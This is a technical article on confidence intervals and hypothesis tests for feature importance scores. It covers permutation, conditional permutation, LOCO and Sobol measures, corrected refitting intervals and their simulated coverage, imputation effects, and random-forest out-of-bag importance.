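# Confidence Intervals and Hypothesis Tests for Feature Importance in Machine Learning

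## What feature importance measures, and what an interval around it describes

Feature importance scores measure how much each input of a prediction model, called a feature, contributes to the accuracy of the model's predictions. For example, a model that predicts heart disease might use age, blood pressure and cholesterol as features. The statistician Leo Breiman proposed the best-known score, permutation importance, in 2001 for random forests, a method that averages many decision trees. Some analysts use importance scores to inspect a model. Others want to learn about the process behind the data, such as which biomarkers provide information about a disease that no other measurement does.

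A score computed from a finite sample would have been different on another sample. Statisticians usually account for this variation with a confidence interval or a hypothesis test. For feature importance, they first need to specify which quantity the score estimates, because several different quantities are called "importance" and they can differ tenfold on the same data.

### Models, losses and test data

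The features are $X = (X_1, \dots, X_p)$, the outcome is $Y$, and $X_{-j}$ denotes all features except $X_j$. A supervised learning algorithm takes a training set of observed pairs $(X, Y)$ and returns a model $\hat f$, a function that predicts $Y$ from $X$. A loss $L(y, \hat y)$ measures the error of one prediction; squared loss is $(y - \hat y)^2$. The expected loss $\mathbb{E}[L(Y, \hat f(X))]$ is the average loss over the population the data come from. Under squared loss, no function of the features has a smaller expected loss than the regression function $m(x) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X = x]$, the mean outcome among cases with features $x$.

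Analysts can't observe the whole population, so they estimate expected loss by averaging the loss over a test set, a set of observations not used in training. Importance scores, like accuracy figures, need test data because a flexible model fits some of the noise it trains on. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier experiments in which this overfitting made features of pure noise look important on the training data.

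### Four measures

**Permutation importance** is the rise in a model's expected loss when an analyst shuffles one feature's values across observations:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, \hat f(X'_j, X_{-j}))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, \hat f(X))\big],$$

where $X'_j$ has the same distribution as $X_j$ but is independent of everything else. In practice the analyst scores the test set, shuffles column $j$, scores it again and subtracts. The model stays as it was, which makes the method cheap. But the shuffle also cuts the tie between $X_j$ and the other features. If height and weight are both in the data, some shuffled rows will pair a height of two metres with the weight of a small child.

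**Conditional permutation importance** uses the same formula but draws the replacement $\tilde X_j$ from the distribution of $X_j$ given $X_{-j}$. The tall person now receives a weight that is plausible for a tall person, chosen without regard to $Y$. This method requires a conditional sampler, which is an estimated rule for making such draws.

**Leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO)** drops the column and retrains. With $\hat f_{-j}$ for the model that the same algorithm produces without feature $j$, it equals

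$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, \hat f_{-j}(X_{-j}))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, \hat f(X))\big].$$

**The total Sobol index** replaces both trained models with the best possible ones. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *Conditional Feature Importance revisited*, write it as

$$\psi_j = \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, m_{-j}(X_{-j}))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, m(X))\big], \qquad m_{-j}(X_{-j}) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_{-j}].$$

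The index is a property of the population, like a mean or a correlation, so this formula contains no fitted model. It comes from the study of computer simulations, where analysts asked how much of an output's variance remains once every input but one is fixed (*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, 2026). Under squared loss, the index also equals $\mathbb{E}[(m(X) - m_{-j}(X_{-j}))^2]$, the mean squared difference between the best prediction with the feature and the best prediction without it.

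The total Sobol index measures only what a feature adds to the others, so it can differ from how well the feature predicts alone. Take two fair coin flips and let $Y$ be 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. Either coin alone is useless for predicting $Y$, yet each has an index of 0.25 under squared loss, because the two together determine $Y$ exactly. If a single feature fully determines $Y$, a noisy copy of it predicts well alone but has an index of zero.

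Importance also depends on the choice of loss. Ewald and colleagues construct a case in which one feature affects the spread of $Y$ but not its mean. The best predictor under squared loss does not use that feature, so the feature's importance is zero even though $Y$ depends on it. Other losses are also valid. *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance* (Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues, 2021) defines importance for classification accuracy, deviance and the area under the ROC curve in the same way, as the best attainable performance with the feature minus the best attainable without it.

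### One example, three values

Let

$$Y = X_1 + X_2 + \varepsilon,$$

where $X_1$ and $X_2$ are standard normal with correlation 0.9, and $\varepsilon$ is independent noise with variance 1. The regression function is $m(x) = x_1 + x_2$. Its errors are exactly $\varepsilon$, so its expected squared loss is 1. Suppose an analyst has this function in hand and asks how important $X_1$ is.

After $X_1$ is shuffled, the model predicts $X'_1 + X_2$. The error is $X_1 - X'_1 + \varepsilon$, a sum of three independent terms, each with variance 1. The expected loss rises from 1 to 3, so the permutation importance is **2**.

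That calculation does not depend on the correlation of 0.9. Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2013), in *Correlation and variable importance in random forests*, prove more generally that when the variables are jointly normal, permutation importance at the true regression function is $2\alpha_j^2 \mathrm{Var}(X_j)$, where $\alpha_j$ is the feature's coefficient. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, derive the matching sample formula for a linear model fitted by least squares, which also has no correlation term. More flexible models depart from this formula when features are correlated, because shuffling then creates points far from any training data at which the models must predict.

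*Conditional permutation importance.* Because the features are normal, $X_1 = 0.9X_2 + U$, where $U$ is independent of $X_2$ and has variance $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$. A conditional draw keeps $0.9X_2$ and replaces $U$ with $\tilde U$, an independent draw from the same distribution, so $\tilde X_1 = 0.9X_2 + \tilde U$. The error becomes $U - \tilde U + \varepsilon$, with variance $0.19 + 0.19 + 1 = 1.38$. The importance is **0.38**.

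*Total Sobol index.* Without $X_1$, the best prediction replaces it with $0.9X_2$, which gives $m_{-1}(X_2) = 1.9X_2$. The error is $U + \varepsilon$, with variance 1.19, and the index is **0.19**.

When the features have correlation $\rho$, permutation importance is $2$, conditional permutation importance is $2(1-\rho^2)$, and the index is $1-\rho^2$. If the features are independent, the two permutation measures are equal and the index is half of either. As $\rho$ approaches 1, conditional permutation importance and the index both go to zero, while permutation importance stays at 2.

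The factor of two between 0.38 and 0.19 holds beyond this example. Replacing $U$ with a random draw $\tilde U$ instead of its mean, zero, increases the expected squared error by exactly the variance of $U$. Reyero Lobo and colleagues show that averaging the model's predictions over $k$ conditional draws before computing the loss gives a result that tends to $(1 + 1/k)$ times the total Sobol index, which is twice the index for one draw and one per cent above it for a hundred.

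All three numbers are correct, but they measure different things. If a hospital stops collecting $X_1$ and rebuilds its model, the mean squared error rises by 0.19. If a software fault scrambles the $X_1$ column while the old model keeps running, the error rises by 2. The same kind of disagreement occurs with real data. Ewald and colleagues fit a random forest to 731 days of bike rentals. They find that permutation importance and LOCO both place temperature, season, humidity and days since the start of the records among the top six features, but in different orders.

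### The fitted model, the learning algorithm and the population

So far the analyst has known the true regression function. An analyst who has a trained model instead must choose what the importance refers to, as well as which measure to use. In *xplainfi*, the documentation of a software package for importance scores, Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026) distinguish importance for one fixed model, importance for a learning algorithm across the models it would produce from training sets of a given size, and importance in the population.

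The example shows how much these can differ. Suppose least squares on 60 training observations returns $\hat f(x) = 1.3x_1 + 0.7x_2$. This result is ordinary, because each coefficient has a standard deviation of about 0.3 at that sample size, and the features are so correlated that an overestimate of one usually goes with an underestimate of the other. The model predicts almost as well as possible, with an expected loss of 1.018 against the optimal 1. For any fixed model $b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$, the same algebra as before gives a permutation importance of $2b_1(1.9 - 0.9b_2)$ and a conditional permutation importance of $0.38b_1$. For LOCO, suppose the refit on $X_2$ alone has slope 1.87.

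| Importance of $X_1$ | Permutation | Conditional permutation | LOCO, or in the population the total Sobol index |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fitted model $1.3x_1 + 0.7x_2$ | 3.30 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Least squares with 60 training observations, averaged over training sets | 2.15 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| The population | 2 | 0.38 | 0.19 |

If the errors in the coefficients had gone the other way, giving $0.7x_1 + 1.3x_2$, the model would have predicted equally well, but the permutation importance of $X_1$ would have been 1.02. A feature's importance can therefore differ by a factor of three between two models that are hard to tell apart by accuracy. Each value is the true permutation importance of its own model.

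A random forest's importances can also differ from the population values. Burk and colleagues simulate $Y = 2X_1 + X_3$ plus a little noise, with two irrelevant features, $X_2$ and $X_4$. $X_2$ has correlation 0.8 with $X_1$. The formula of Gregorutti and colleagues gives population permutation importances of 8, 0, 2 and 0 for $X_1$ to $X_4$. One random forest gives 6.67, 0.15, 1.82 and very nearly 0. More test data would give more precise estimates of this forest's importances, but would not move them to 8 and 2.

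Which randomness belongs in the interval depends on the target.

- *Shuffling.* A different shuffle gives a different score from the same model and the same test set. This source is a nuisance for every target, and an analyst can shrink it at will by shuffling again and averaging. LOCO involves no shuffling.
- *Test data.* A different test set gives a different average loss. This also matters for every target, and only more observations reduce it.
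- *Training data.* A different training set gives a different model. For the importance of one fixed model this is irrelevant by definition. For a learning algorithm or the population it has to be counted.

*Confident Feature Ranking* (2023) reports that the evaluation data contribute more variance to permutation importance than the shuffles do. The same is true in the example. With the true regression function, $n$ test observations and $B$ shuffles, the variance of estimated permutation importance is approximately $(12 + 8/B)/n$, where the 12 comes from the test data and the 8 from the shuffles. At $n = 1{,}000$, going from one shuffle to ten lowers the standard deviation from 0.14 to 0.11, and it stays at 0.11 to two decimal places however many more shuffles are added.

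Variation from the training data is easier to overlook, because an analyst with one model never sees it. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) points out that a trained model is itself a random variable, and that the intervals then available for permutation importance treated it as fixed. Refitting on many training sets exposes this variation but does not remove bias, the systematic gap between what an algorithm produces on average and the truth. In *Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance*, Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues (2023) split the error of a model's importance into variance across refits and squared bias, plus the error from finite test data and sampling. In simulations, they count how often their refitting intervals contain the algorithm's average importance. The intervals are not guaranteed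 to cover the importance under the true regression function, which is a different quantity, unless the bias is negligible.

Researchers disagree about which target should come first. Much of the work on interpretable machine learning starts from the model and treats LOCO and permutation methods as different in kind, because retraining changes the model under study. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2025) argues instead for defining a population quantity first, then choosing an estimator, then proving guarantees for it. On this account, LOCO and half of conditional permutation importance estimate the same number under squared loss, here 0.19, so an analyst may compare them directly. Williamson and colleagues add that a highly predictive feature can score low merely because a particular algorithm makes little use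 of it.

The fixed model is the right target for anyone auditing a model already in service, and the objection of Williamson and colleagues does not apply there. Their objection seems decisive when the claim is a scientific one about the features themselves. But the population target is the most demanding, because it requires fitted models that come close to the best possible predictor, and Ewald and colleagues consider it virtually impossible to be certain of having built one.

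### Standard errors, intervals and tests

The *standard error* of an estimate is its standard deviation over repeated samples, the typical amount by which it would change if someone collected the data again. Take the total Sobol index in the example and suppose for the moment that both $m$ and $m_{-1}$ are known. Each test observation contributes a difference in loss,

$$(U + \varepsilon)^2 - \varepsilon^2 = U^2 + 2U\varepsilon,$$

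which has mean 0.19 and variance $2(0.19)^2 + 4(0.19) = 0.83$, so a standard deviation of 0.91. The average over 1,000 test observations has a standard error of $0.91/\sqrt{1000} = 0.029$.

A *confidence interval* is a range computed from the data by a rule that should capture the true value in a stated share of repeated samples. The usual 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors, here about 0.06, on either side of the estimate. *Coverage* is the share of repeated samples in which the interval actually contains the true value. If coverage is 70 per cent when it should be 95, the intervals are too narrow or centred in the wrong place.

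Coverage is defined only relative to a specified true value. With 1,000 test observations, a typical interval for permutation importance at the true regression function runs from 1.8 to 2.2, which is suitable if the true value is 2 but far off if it is 0.19. It matters as much whether the true value is the importance for the fitted model or for the population. An interval for the fitted model $1.3x_1 + 0.7x_2$ that accounts only for randomness in the shuffling and test data converges to 3.30 as the test set grows. Its coverage of that model's importance can be perfect while its coverage of the population value, 2, falls towards zero.

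A *hypothesis test* assesses whether the data are compatible with a specific claim, the null hypothesis. The most relevant one here is the zero-importance null, which states that a feature adds nothing to prediction once the others are known. A *type I error* is the rejection of a true null, which here means concluding that a useless feature matters. Analysts commonly accept a 5 per cent rate of type I error. *Power* is the probability of rejecting a false null. With only 100 test observations, the standard error above grows to 0.091, and a one-sided 5 per cent test would reject the zero-importance null for $X_1$ in roughly two out of three samples.

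That calculation relies on a standard error bounded away from zero. If $X_j$ adds nothing, then $m$ and $m_{-j}$ are the same function, so the two losses are equal for every observation and their differences have zero variance. The normal approximation behind the usual interval therefore fails exactly when the null hypothesis of zero importance is true.

In practice, $m$ and $m_{-1}$ are also unknown. Statisticians call them *nuisance functions* because an analyst must estimate them only to get the importance value. For conditional permutation importance, the conditional distribution of $X_1$ given $X_2$ is a nuisance function too. Errors in these estimates carry over into the importance score, and a flexible learning algorithm's errors generally shrink more slowly than the standard error, which shrinks at the rate $1/\sqrt{n}$. Without correction, these errors can shift the centre of an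 interval away from the truth by more than the interval's width. Influence functions and cross-fitting are the main tools for preventing this.

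## Intervals from repeated shuffles and repeated refits

### The spread over shuffles

Common software for permutation importance takes a trained model, shuffles each column several times, and reports the average score with its standard deviation across shuffles. The Python library scikit-learn does this, with five shuffles by default. Plots usually show the spread as error bars, which readers can easily mistake for confidence intervals.

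The error bars leave out most of the uncertainty, because every shuffle uses the same model and the same test set. In the earlier example of two correlated features, the estimate's variance is about $(12 + 8/B)/n$ for $n$ test observations and $B$ shuffles, but the spread over shuffles reflects only the 8. With 1,000 test observations, scores from single shuffles have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{8/1000} = 0.089$. Dividing by $\sqrt{B}$ gives the apparent standard error of the average.

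| Shuffles | Apparent standard error | Actual standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.040 | 0.117 |
| 10 | 0.028 | 0.113 |
| 100 | 0.009 | 0.110 |
| 1,000 | 0.003 | 0.110 |

A 95 per cent interval computed from 100 shuffles extends only 0.018 on either side of the estimate and contains the true value in about 13 per cent of test sets. With 1,000 shuffles, it contains the true value in about 4 per cent. Extra shuffles therefore improve the estimate slightly but make the interval much less likely to contain the true value. The standard deviation before division by $\sqrt{B}$ does not shrink as shuffles are added, but it measures only how much results vary from one shuffle to another.

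### An interval for one fixed model

To include the test data, the analyst needs to look at individual observations. For test observation $i$, let $d_i$ be the model's loss with feature $j$ replaced, averaged over $r$ replacement values, minus its loss on the original row:

$$d_i = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{k=1}^{r} L\big(y_i, \hat f(\tilde x_{ij}^{(k)}, x_{i,-j})\big) - L\big(y_i, \hat f(x_i)\big).$$

The estimated importance is the mean $\bar d$. Molnar and colleagues take the standard deviation $s_d$ of these differences and form the interval $\bar d \pm t\, s_d/\sqrt{n}$, where $t$ is the appropriate quantile of the t-distribution with $n - 1$ degrees of freedom. Both losses in a row involve the same outcome $y_i$, so subtracting one from the other cancels part of its noise.

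This formula treats the differences as independent, which is correct if each replacement value is a fresh draw from the feature's distribution. Shuffling a test column differs slightly because each row's replacement is another row's value. If the test set happens to contain unusually spread-out values of $X_1$, the shuffled losses of all rows rise together, and $s_d$ does not reflect this. In the example with many shuffles, $s_d^2$ is near 6, while the estimate's variance is $12/n$, so the nominal 95 per cent interval covers the true value about 83 per cent of the time. To correct this, an analyst can add to each $d_i$ the average loss that results when row $i$'s value of the feature replaces the values in other rows, and then compute the standard deviation. This raises $s_d^2$ to about 12.

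Even the repaired interval is computed for one fixed model. Molnar and colleagues mention a decision tree that never splits on some feature, and so gives it zero importance, although a tree grown on a slightly different sample might use it. For such a tree every $d_i$ is exactly zero, so the interval runs from zero to zero. This interval is correct for that tree but would be badly overconfident if applied to the feature in general or to other trees grown on this kind of data.

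### Refits on overlapping data

To capture variation from training, the analyst splits the data into training and test parts in $m$ different ways, fitting a model and computing the importance for each split. The average of the $m$ scores estimates the importance for the learning algorithm. The naive standard error is $s/\sqrt{m}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the scores.

That would be correct if each refit used new data. Usually there is only one dataset, and every split selects from the same rows. Analysts make the splits by subsampling, which draws training rows without replacement, or by the bootstrap, which draws them with replacement and tests on the rows left out. Either way the scores are correlated, so their average varies more than it would if they were independent, because averaging cannot remove an error that all the refits share. The scores also differ less from one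 another, so $s$ is too small.

Suppose each score has variance $\sigma^2$ and each pair of scores has correlation $\rho$. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{average}) = \sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{m}\right), \qquad \mathbb{E}[s^2] = \sigma^2(1-\rho).$$

Dividing the first by the second gives the factor by which to multiply $s^2$:

$$\frac{1}{m} + \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}.$$

The naive formula has only the $1/m$. The data from one set of splits do not reveal $\rho$, so someone has to supply it. Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, were concerned with comparisons of learning algorithms, where most significance tests ignored the variability due to the choice of training set. Their correction amounts to setting $\rho$ equal to the share of the data used for testing, $n_{\text{test}}/(n_{\text{test}} + n_{\text{train}})$. The factor becomes

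$$\frac{1}{m} + \frac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}.$$

With 25 refits, each using 90 per cent of the data for training and 10 per cent for testing, the naive factor is $1/25 = 0.04$ and the corrected factor is $0.04 + 1/9 = 0.151$. The correction therefore multiplies the standard error by $\sqrt{0.151/0.04} = 1.94$. If the 25 scores have a standard deviation of $s = 0.30$, the standard error rises from 0.060 to 0.117, and the 95 per cent interval extends 0.24 on either side of the average instead of 0.12. As the number of refits grows, the naive standard error goes to zero, but the corrected one never falls below $s/3$.

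The choice of $\rho$ is exact if the model is a fixed function that doesn't change between refits. The scores are then averages over random subsets of the same rows, and their correlation equals the share of rows used for testing. Real models do change, and two models trained on mostly the same rows make similar mistakes. The choice of $\rho$ assumes that the correlation depends only on how many observations the refits share, not on which ones, and Molnar and colleagues describe this assumption as usually wrong.

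### How often the corrected intervals cover

Molnar and colleagues test the correction on simulated data from a linear process, $Y = X_1 - X_2 + \varepsilon$, and a nonlinear one, $Y = X_1 - \sqrt{1 - X_2} + X_3X_4 + (X_4/10)^2 + \varepsilon$. All features are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the noise is standard normal. They fit linear models, single trees and random forests to 100 or 1,000 observations, with 15 refits, each trained on about 63 per cent of the data. They repeat this 10,000 times and count how often a nominal 95 per cent interval contains the algorithm's average importance, which they obtain from 10,000 separate runs. The results below are for 1,000 observations.

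| Process and model | Bootstrap, naive | Bootstrap, corrected | Subsampling, naive | Subsampling, corrected | New data for every refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear process, linear model | 25% | 68% | 21% | 60% | 95% |
| Linear process, random forest | 42% | 90% | 38% | 86% | 95% |
| Linear process, tree | 42% | 90% | 34% | 81% | 95% |
| Non-linear process, linear model | 25% | 67% | 21% | 59% | 95% |
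| Non-linear process, random forest | 41% | 89% | 38% | 86% | 95% |
| Non-linear process, tree | 58% | 97% | 46% | 92% | 95% |

The last column shows that the naive formula works when every refit uses new data, which confirms that shared data cause the problem. On a single dataset, the naive intervals are close to useless. The correction improves coverage a great deal in every case and brings it most of the way to 95 per cent for forests and trees. For linear models, the corrected intervals still miss about a third of the time or more.

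It seems odd that the simplest and most stable model does worst, but the algebra of least squares suggests why. Take $X_1$ in the linear process, centred at its mean, and average out the shuffling noise. Apart from a small term for the spread of $X_1$ in the test set, the importance score is approximately a constant plus

$$2 \times \text{average of } \varepsilon X_1 \text{ over training rows} \; + \; 2 \times \text{average of } \varepsilon X_1 \text{ over test rows}.$$

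A row with a large positive $\varepsilon X_1$ raises the score whether it is used for training or testing. Each refit moves the same rows between the two averages, so the scores barely change even when all of them are wrong. With a half-and-half split, the sum of the two averages would be identical in every refit. With 63 per cent of the data used for training, the correlation between scores from different refits is about 0.93, whereas the correction assumes 0.37. Shuffling noise left in the scores lowers the true correlation somewhat.

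Adding refits does not help with this. Molnar and colleagues vary the number from 2 to 30 and find that coverage gets worse as the intervals narrow. The formula implies this when its second term is too small, because a larger $m$ shrinks the $1/m$ term that had been making up some of the shortfall. The intervals are very wide below about 10 refits and hardly narrow beyond about 20. Molnar and colleagues recommend around 15 refits, and prefer the bootstrap for analysts who want to be cautious. However, the bootstrap duplicates rows, so if the algorithm tunes its settings by splitting the training data again, copies of one row can end up on both sides of that inner split.

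How often an interval covers the population value also depends on the algorithm's bias. Molnar and colleagues prove that if an algorithm's predictions are right on average, then under squared loss its average conditional permutation importance equals the population value. Ordinary permutation importance has no such guarantee, which is why, for least squares on 60 observations, the average conditional importance matched the population value but the average ordinary importance did not. Many popular algorithms are biased by design. The lasso, for example, shrinks coefficients towards zero to reduce variance.

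Molnar and colleagues compute conditional permutation importance on a heart disease dataset of 918 patients, first for one random forest and then for 15 refits. Cholesterol and the resting electrocardiogram rank near the top for the single forest, but sex and a measure of the heart's response to exercise rank above them when importance is averaged over the refits. Under both approaches, the intervals exclude zero for only the same two features, the type of chest pain and the slope of one segment of the electrocardiogram.

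### The case for a heuristic

No one has proved that the corrected interval reaches its stated coverage, even in large samples. The best evidence in its favour comes from a related problem, constructing intervals for a model's expected loss. *Constructing Confidence Intervals for "the" Generalization Error* (Schulz-Kümpel, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) compares 13 kinds of interval on 19 data-generating processes, with seven learning algorithms and datasets of up to 10,000 observations.

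The corrected interval was one of the three best methods and needed the least computation of the three. For datasets larger than about 100 observations, they recommend it with at least 25 refits and 90 per cent of the data for training, the only split ratio they find sensible. Refitting on two-thirds of the data gives an interval for models trained on that much data. For trees and forests, which keep improving with more data, those models are noticeably worse than the one the analyst will use. For very small datasets, they prefer two methods that need more computation. One is nested cross-validation, which runs a second round of cross-validation inside each training set to measure how inaccurate its error estimates are. The other, called conservative-Z, repeatedly splits the dataset into halves that share no rows and compares the estimates from each half.

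Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues respond to the complaint about missing proofs by arguing that the lack of a proof that an interval is exact does not make it less valid. They add that a proof might not be worth the effort, because it would concern the limit of infinite data and might matter little for a small dataset. They also cite an older result that no universally unbiased estimator exists for the variance of $K$-fold cross-validation, so a clean replacement is unlikely. Molnar and colleagues defend the correction more modestly, as the best approach available and a vast improvement over no correction.

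This defence is convincing for expected loss but less so for importance, and the least-squares example shows why. Expected loss is flat near the best-fitting coefficients, so small training errors hardly change it, and the scores behave almost like those of a fixed function. Importance changes in proportion to the coefficient, so training errors affect it directly. A 90/10 split should still help. By the same algebra as before, the correlation between refits falls to 0.36, against an assumed 0.10. With 25 refits, the corrected standard error would then be about half of what it should be, compared with about a fifth for 15 refits at the 63 per cent split. That would be an improvement, but the intervals would still be far from valid.

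Correlated features are another reason for caution. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues excluded three data-generating processes from their main comparison because every method did very badly on them under the standard losses. These processes had extreme outliers, heavy-tailed outcomes or highly correlated features, and the correlation was especially a problem for linear models. Coverage on them improved considerably with losses that limit the influence of outliers.

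### Missing values

The calculations so far assume complete data. Analysts often fill in missing values first (imputation) and then treat them as measured data. Golchian and Wright (2025) study how this affects coverage in *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods*. They use the two processes of Molnar and colleagues with correlated normal features, delete 10, 20 or 40 per cent of the values, and impute them. They then compute refitting intervals for linear models and for XGBoost, a method that builds many small trees in sequence. They repeat this 1,000 times and compare the intervals with average importances from complete data.

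Single imputation fills each gap once. Golchian and Wright try two versions, one that inserts the feature's mean and one, MissForest, that predicts the missing value with random forests. Multiple imputation instead fills the gaps several times with different plausible values. The analyst computes an importance and its variance on each of the $M$ completed datasets, then combines them by a rule due to the statistician Donald Rubin:

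$$\text{total variance} = W + \left(1 + \frac{1}{M}\right)V,$$

where $W$ is the average of the $M$ variances and $V$ is the variance of the importances between completed datasets. Single imputation has no way to estimate $V$ and in effect sets it to zero.

With 40 per cent of values missing, coverage for permutation importance was poor under both kinds of single imputation, and mean imputation was the worse of the two. Its intervals became narrower as more data went missing, because replacing extreme values with average ones makes the data look less variable than they are. Its importance estimates were also biased. MissForest did nearly as well as complete data with 10 per cent missing, but got worse as more values were missing. Multiple imputation did much better, and for the linear process its coverage was often higher than that of the complete data. Golchian and Wright do not take this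 as a sign of quality, because they think their multiple imputation overstates the variance while the bootstrap understates it. They warn that the two errors may not cancel in other datasets.

They also delete 40 per cent of the values in a dataset of 1,599 red wines used to predict a quality score. XGBoost's mean squared error is 0.41 on the complete data, 0.42 with multiple imputation and 0.48 with mean imputation. Under mean imputation, the importance of alcohol, the strongest predictor, drops drastically and its interval narrows. An analyst who looked only at prediction error would have little warning of these changes. Multiple imputation takes a lot of computation, since 40 imputations with 15 refits each require 600 fitted models.

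### What the xplainfi package offers

Few packages compute any of these intervals. Burk and colleagues compare xplainfi, their R package, with six other R packages and two in Python. Among the R packages, only xplainfi and vimp provide intervals or tests for importance. The vimp package implements the population approach of Williamson and colleagues. In Python, fippy offers simple intervals, mainly for fixed models.

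In xplainfi the user chooses a learning algorithm, a loss, a way of splitting the data and an importance measure. The measures include permutation importance, conditional permutation importance with a choice of conditional samplers, and LOCO. For any of them the package can report:

- *Raw intervals*, which use the naive formula. The package includes these for comparison only, and Burk and colleagues call them invalid for inference.
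- *Quantiles* of the scores across refits. These show how stable the scores are, without a claim to coverage.
- *Corrected intervals*, which use the Nadeau–Bengio factor. The package warns the user if there are fewer than 10 refits. Burk and colleagues consider their use with measures other than permutation importance experimental.

LOCO and conditional permutation importance also have tests based on loss differences for individual test observations. According to mlr-org's manual, *Package 'xplainfi'*, the test for conditional permutation importance, called conditional predictive impact, is sure to be valid only with a single split into training and test data. With cross-validation, bootstrap or subsampling, the overlap between training sets may affect its validity. The package can adjust p-values when a user tests many features at once, but it adjusts the matching intervals only under the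 Bonferroni method, the simplest and strictest of the adjustments. For the permutation importance of one fixed model, the corrected interval is unavailable because it needs several refits. However, the package returns the loss differences row by row, so a user can compute the paired interval by hand.

In one worked example, Burk and colleagues return to their simulation $Y = 2X_1 + X_3$ plus noise, in which $X_2$ has correlation 0.8 with $X_1$ and no effect of its own. They refit XGBoost ten times and measure importance as the loss in $R^2$, the share of the outcome's variance that the model explains. $X_2$ gets an importance of 0.0011, with a corrected interval from 0.0005 to 0.0017 and a p-value of 0.004. The population value is zero, but the interval refers to XGBoost trained on samples of this size, which makes slight use of $X_2$ as a stand-in for $X_1$. The interval is calculated correctly,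 but a user who took it as evidence about the population would wrongly conclude that $X_2$ matters there.

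## Permutation importance in random forests: a limit theorem and the effect of correlated features

The intervals described so far apply to any learning algorithm. Breiman designed permutation importance for random forests, and his version needs no separate test set. In 2013, Gregorutti and colleagues still called it an open problem whether the importances from Breiman's forests converge to their population values. Statisticians have since proved that they do, and in 2024 one group proved that the distribution of these importances approaches a normal distribution, which the usual confidence interval relies on. Both proofs require conditions that ordinary forests and data often violate.

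### Out-of-bag importance

A forest grows each tree on a bootstrap sample of $n$ rows from the $n$ available. Any given row escapes all $n$ draws with probability $(1 - 1/n)^n$, or about 0.368. Every tree therefore has its own small test set, its *out-of-bag* rows. Breiman's importance for feature $j$ takes four steps:

1. Predict the outcome for each tree's out-of-bag rows, using that tree alone, and record the mean squared error.
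2. Shuffle column $j$ among those rows.
3. Predict again with the same tree and subtract the first error from the second.
4. Average the differences over all the trees.

This requires no refitting, but it scores individual trees rather than the forest's averaged prediction. Software packages also differ in how they define permutation importance, which is also called "mean decrease accuracy" (MDA). Bénard, Da Veiga and Scornet (2021), in *MDA for random forests*, found three definitions in common use. The R packages ranger and randomForestSRC follow the four steps above. The Python library scikit-learn shuffles a separate test set and scores the whole forest. randomForestSRC can also score the whole forest on out-of-bag rows, with a fresh shuffle for every tree. A fourth package, randomForest, follows Breiman's steps but divides the result by the standard deviation of the differences. This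 can inflate the score of a useless feature, because the standard deviation of its differences is close to zero.

Bénard and colleagues prove that the tree-by-tree version and the test-set version converge to the same value. The whole-forest out-of-bag version converges to half of that value if the features are independent or the regression function has no interactions. It is smaller because every tree gets its own shuffle, so averaging the trees' predictions averages over many replacement values and removes the variance that a single replacement adds. The factor of $1 + 1/k$ for conditional draws has the same cause. Two packages that use different versions can therefore correctly give importances of 1 and 2 for the same feature.

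### Intervals from small subsamples

Ishwaran and Lu (2018), in *Standard errors and confidence intervals for variable importance in random forest regression*, explain why simply bootstrapping the whole procedure fails to give a correct standard error. A bootstrap dataset contains duplicate rows, and each tree then draws its own bootstrap sample from it. One copy of a row can train a tree while another copy counts as out-of-bag for the same tree, so the test set is no longer independent of the tree. Only about 16.4 per cent of the rows are truly out-of-bag. An analyst can discard the out-of-bag copies of training rows, but this repaired bootstrap is hundreds of times slower than the alternative Ishwaran and Lu propose.

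Their alternative is to draw $b$ rows without replacement, with $b$ much smaller than $n$, grow a complete forest on them and compute its importances $\hat I_k$. The analyst repeats this $K$ times. If the variance of an importance shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, then its variance at sample size $b$ is $n/b$ times too large, and rescaling gives

$$\hat v = \frac{b}{n} \cdot \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(\hat I_k - \bar I\big)^2 .$$

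The refitting intervals of the previous section reuse most of the data in every refit, so they must assume a correlation to account for the overlap. Small subsamples hardly overlap and need no such assumption. However, forests fitted to them are poor. They detect strong features only weakly, and their importances for these features vary too little. A second estimator, the delete-$d$ jackknife, compensates by measuring the spread around the importance $\hat I$ from the full dataset instead of around the mean $\bar I$, and by using the factor $b/(n-b)$. Its variance estimate is always larger than that of the first estimator.

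Ishwaran and Lu tested these estimators on 12 regression processes with 250 observations and 20 independent features, many of them noise. They used 100 subsamples and repeated each experiment 250 times. With $b = \sqrt{n}$, about 16 rows, plain subsampling underestimated the standard errors of strong features and gave intervals that were too narrow, while the jackknife did much better. With $b = n^{3/4}$, about 63 rows, the nominal 90 per cent intervals had average coverage of 92 per cent for plain subsampling and 97 per cent for the jackknife and the repaired bootstrap. All three methods gave intervals that were too wide for features of little importance, which makes noise features less likely to be mistaken for important ones.

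For everyday use, they recommend the jackknife with $b = \sqrt{n}$ because it is fast. The function *subsample.rfsrc* in randomForestSRC computes these intervals. In data on 2,231 patients with systolic heart failure, 742 of whom died, blood urea nitrogen, exercise time and peak oxygen uptake had the largest importances. The interval for sex also excluded zero, which they find interesting because clinicians often underrate sex as a predictor of heart failure.

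These coverage figures are good, but Ishwaran and Lu do not say whether the figures refer to the true importance, which they define as the limit for infinite data, or to the average importance at 250 observations, which they also compute. For a forest, these two values can be far apart, as they were in the simulation by Burk and colleagues.

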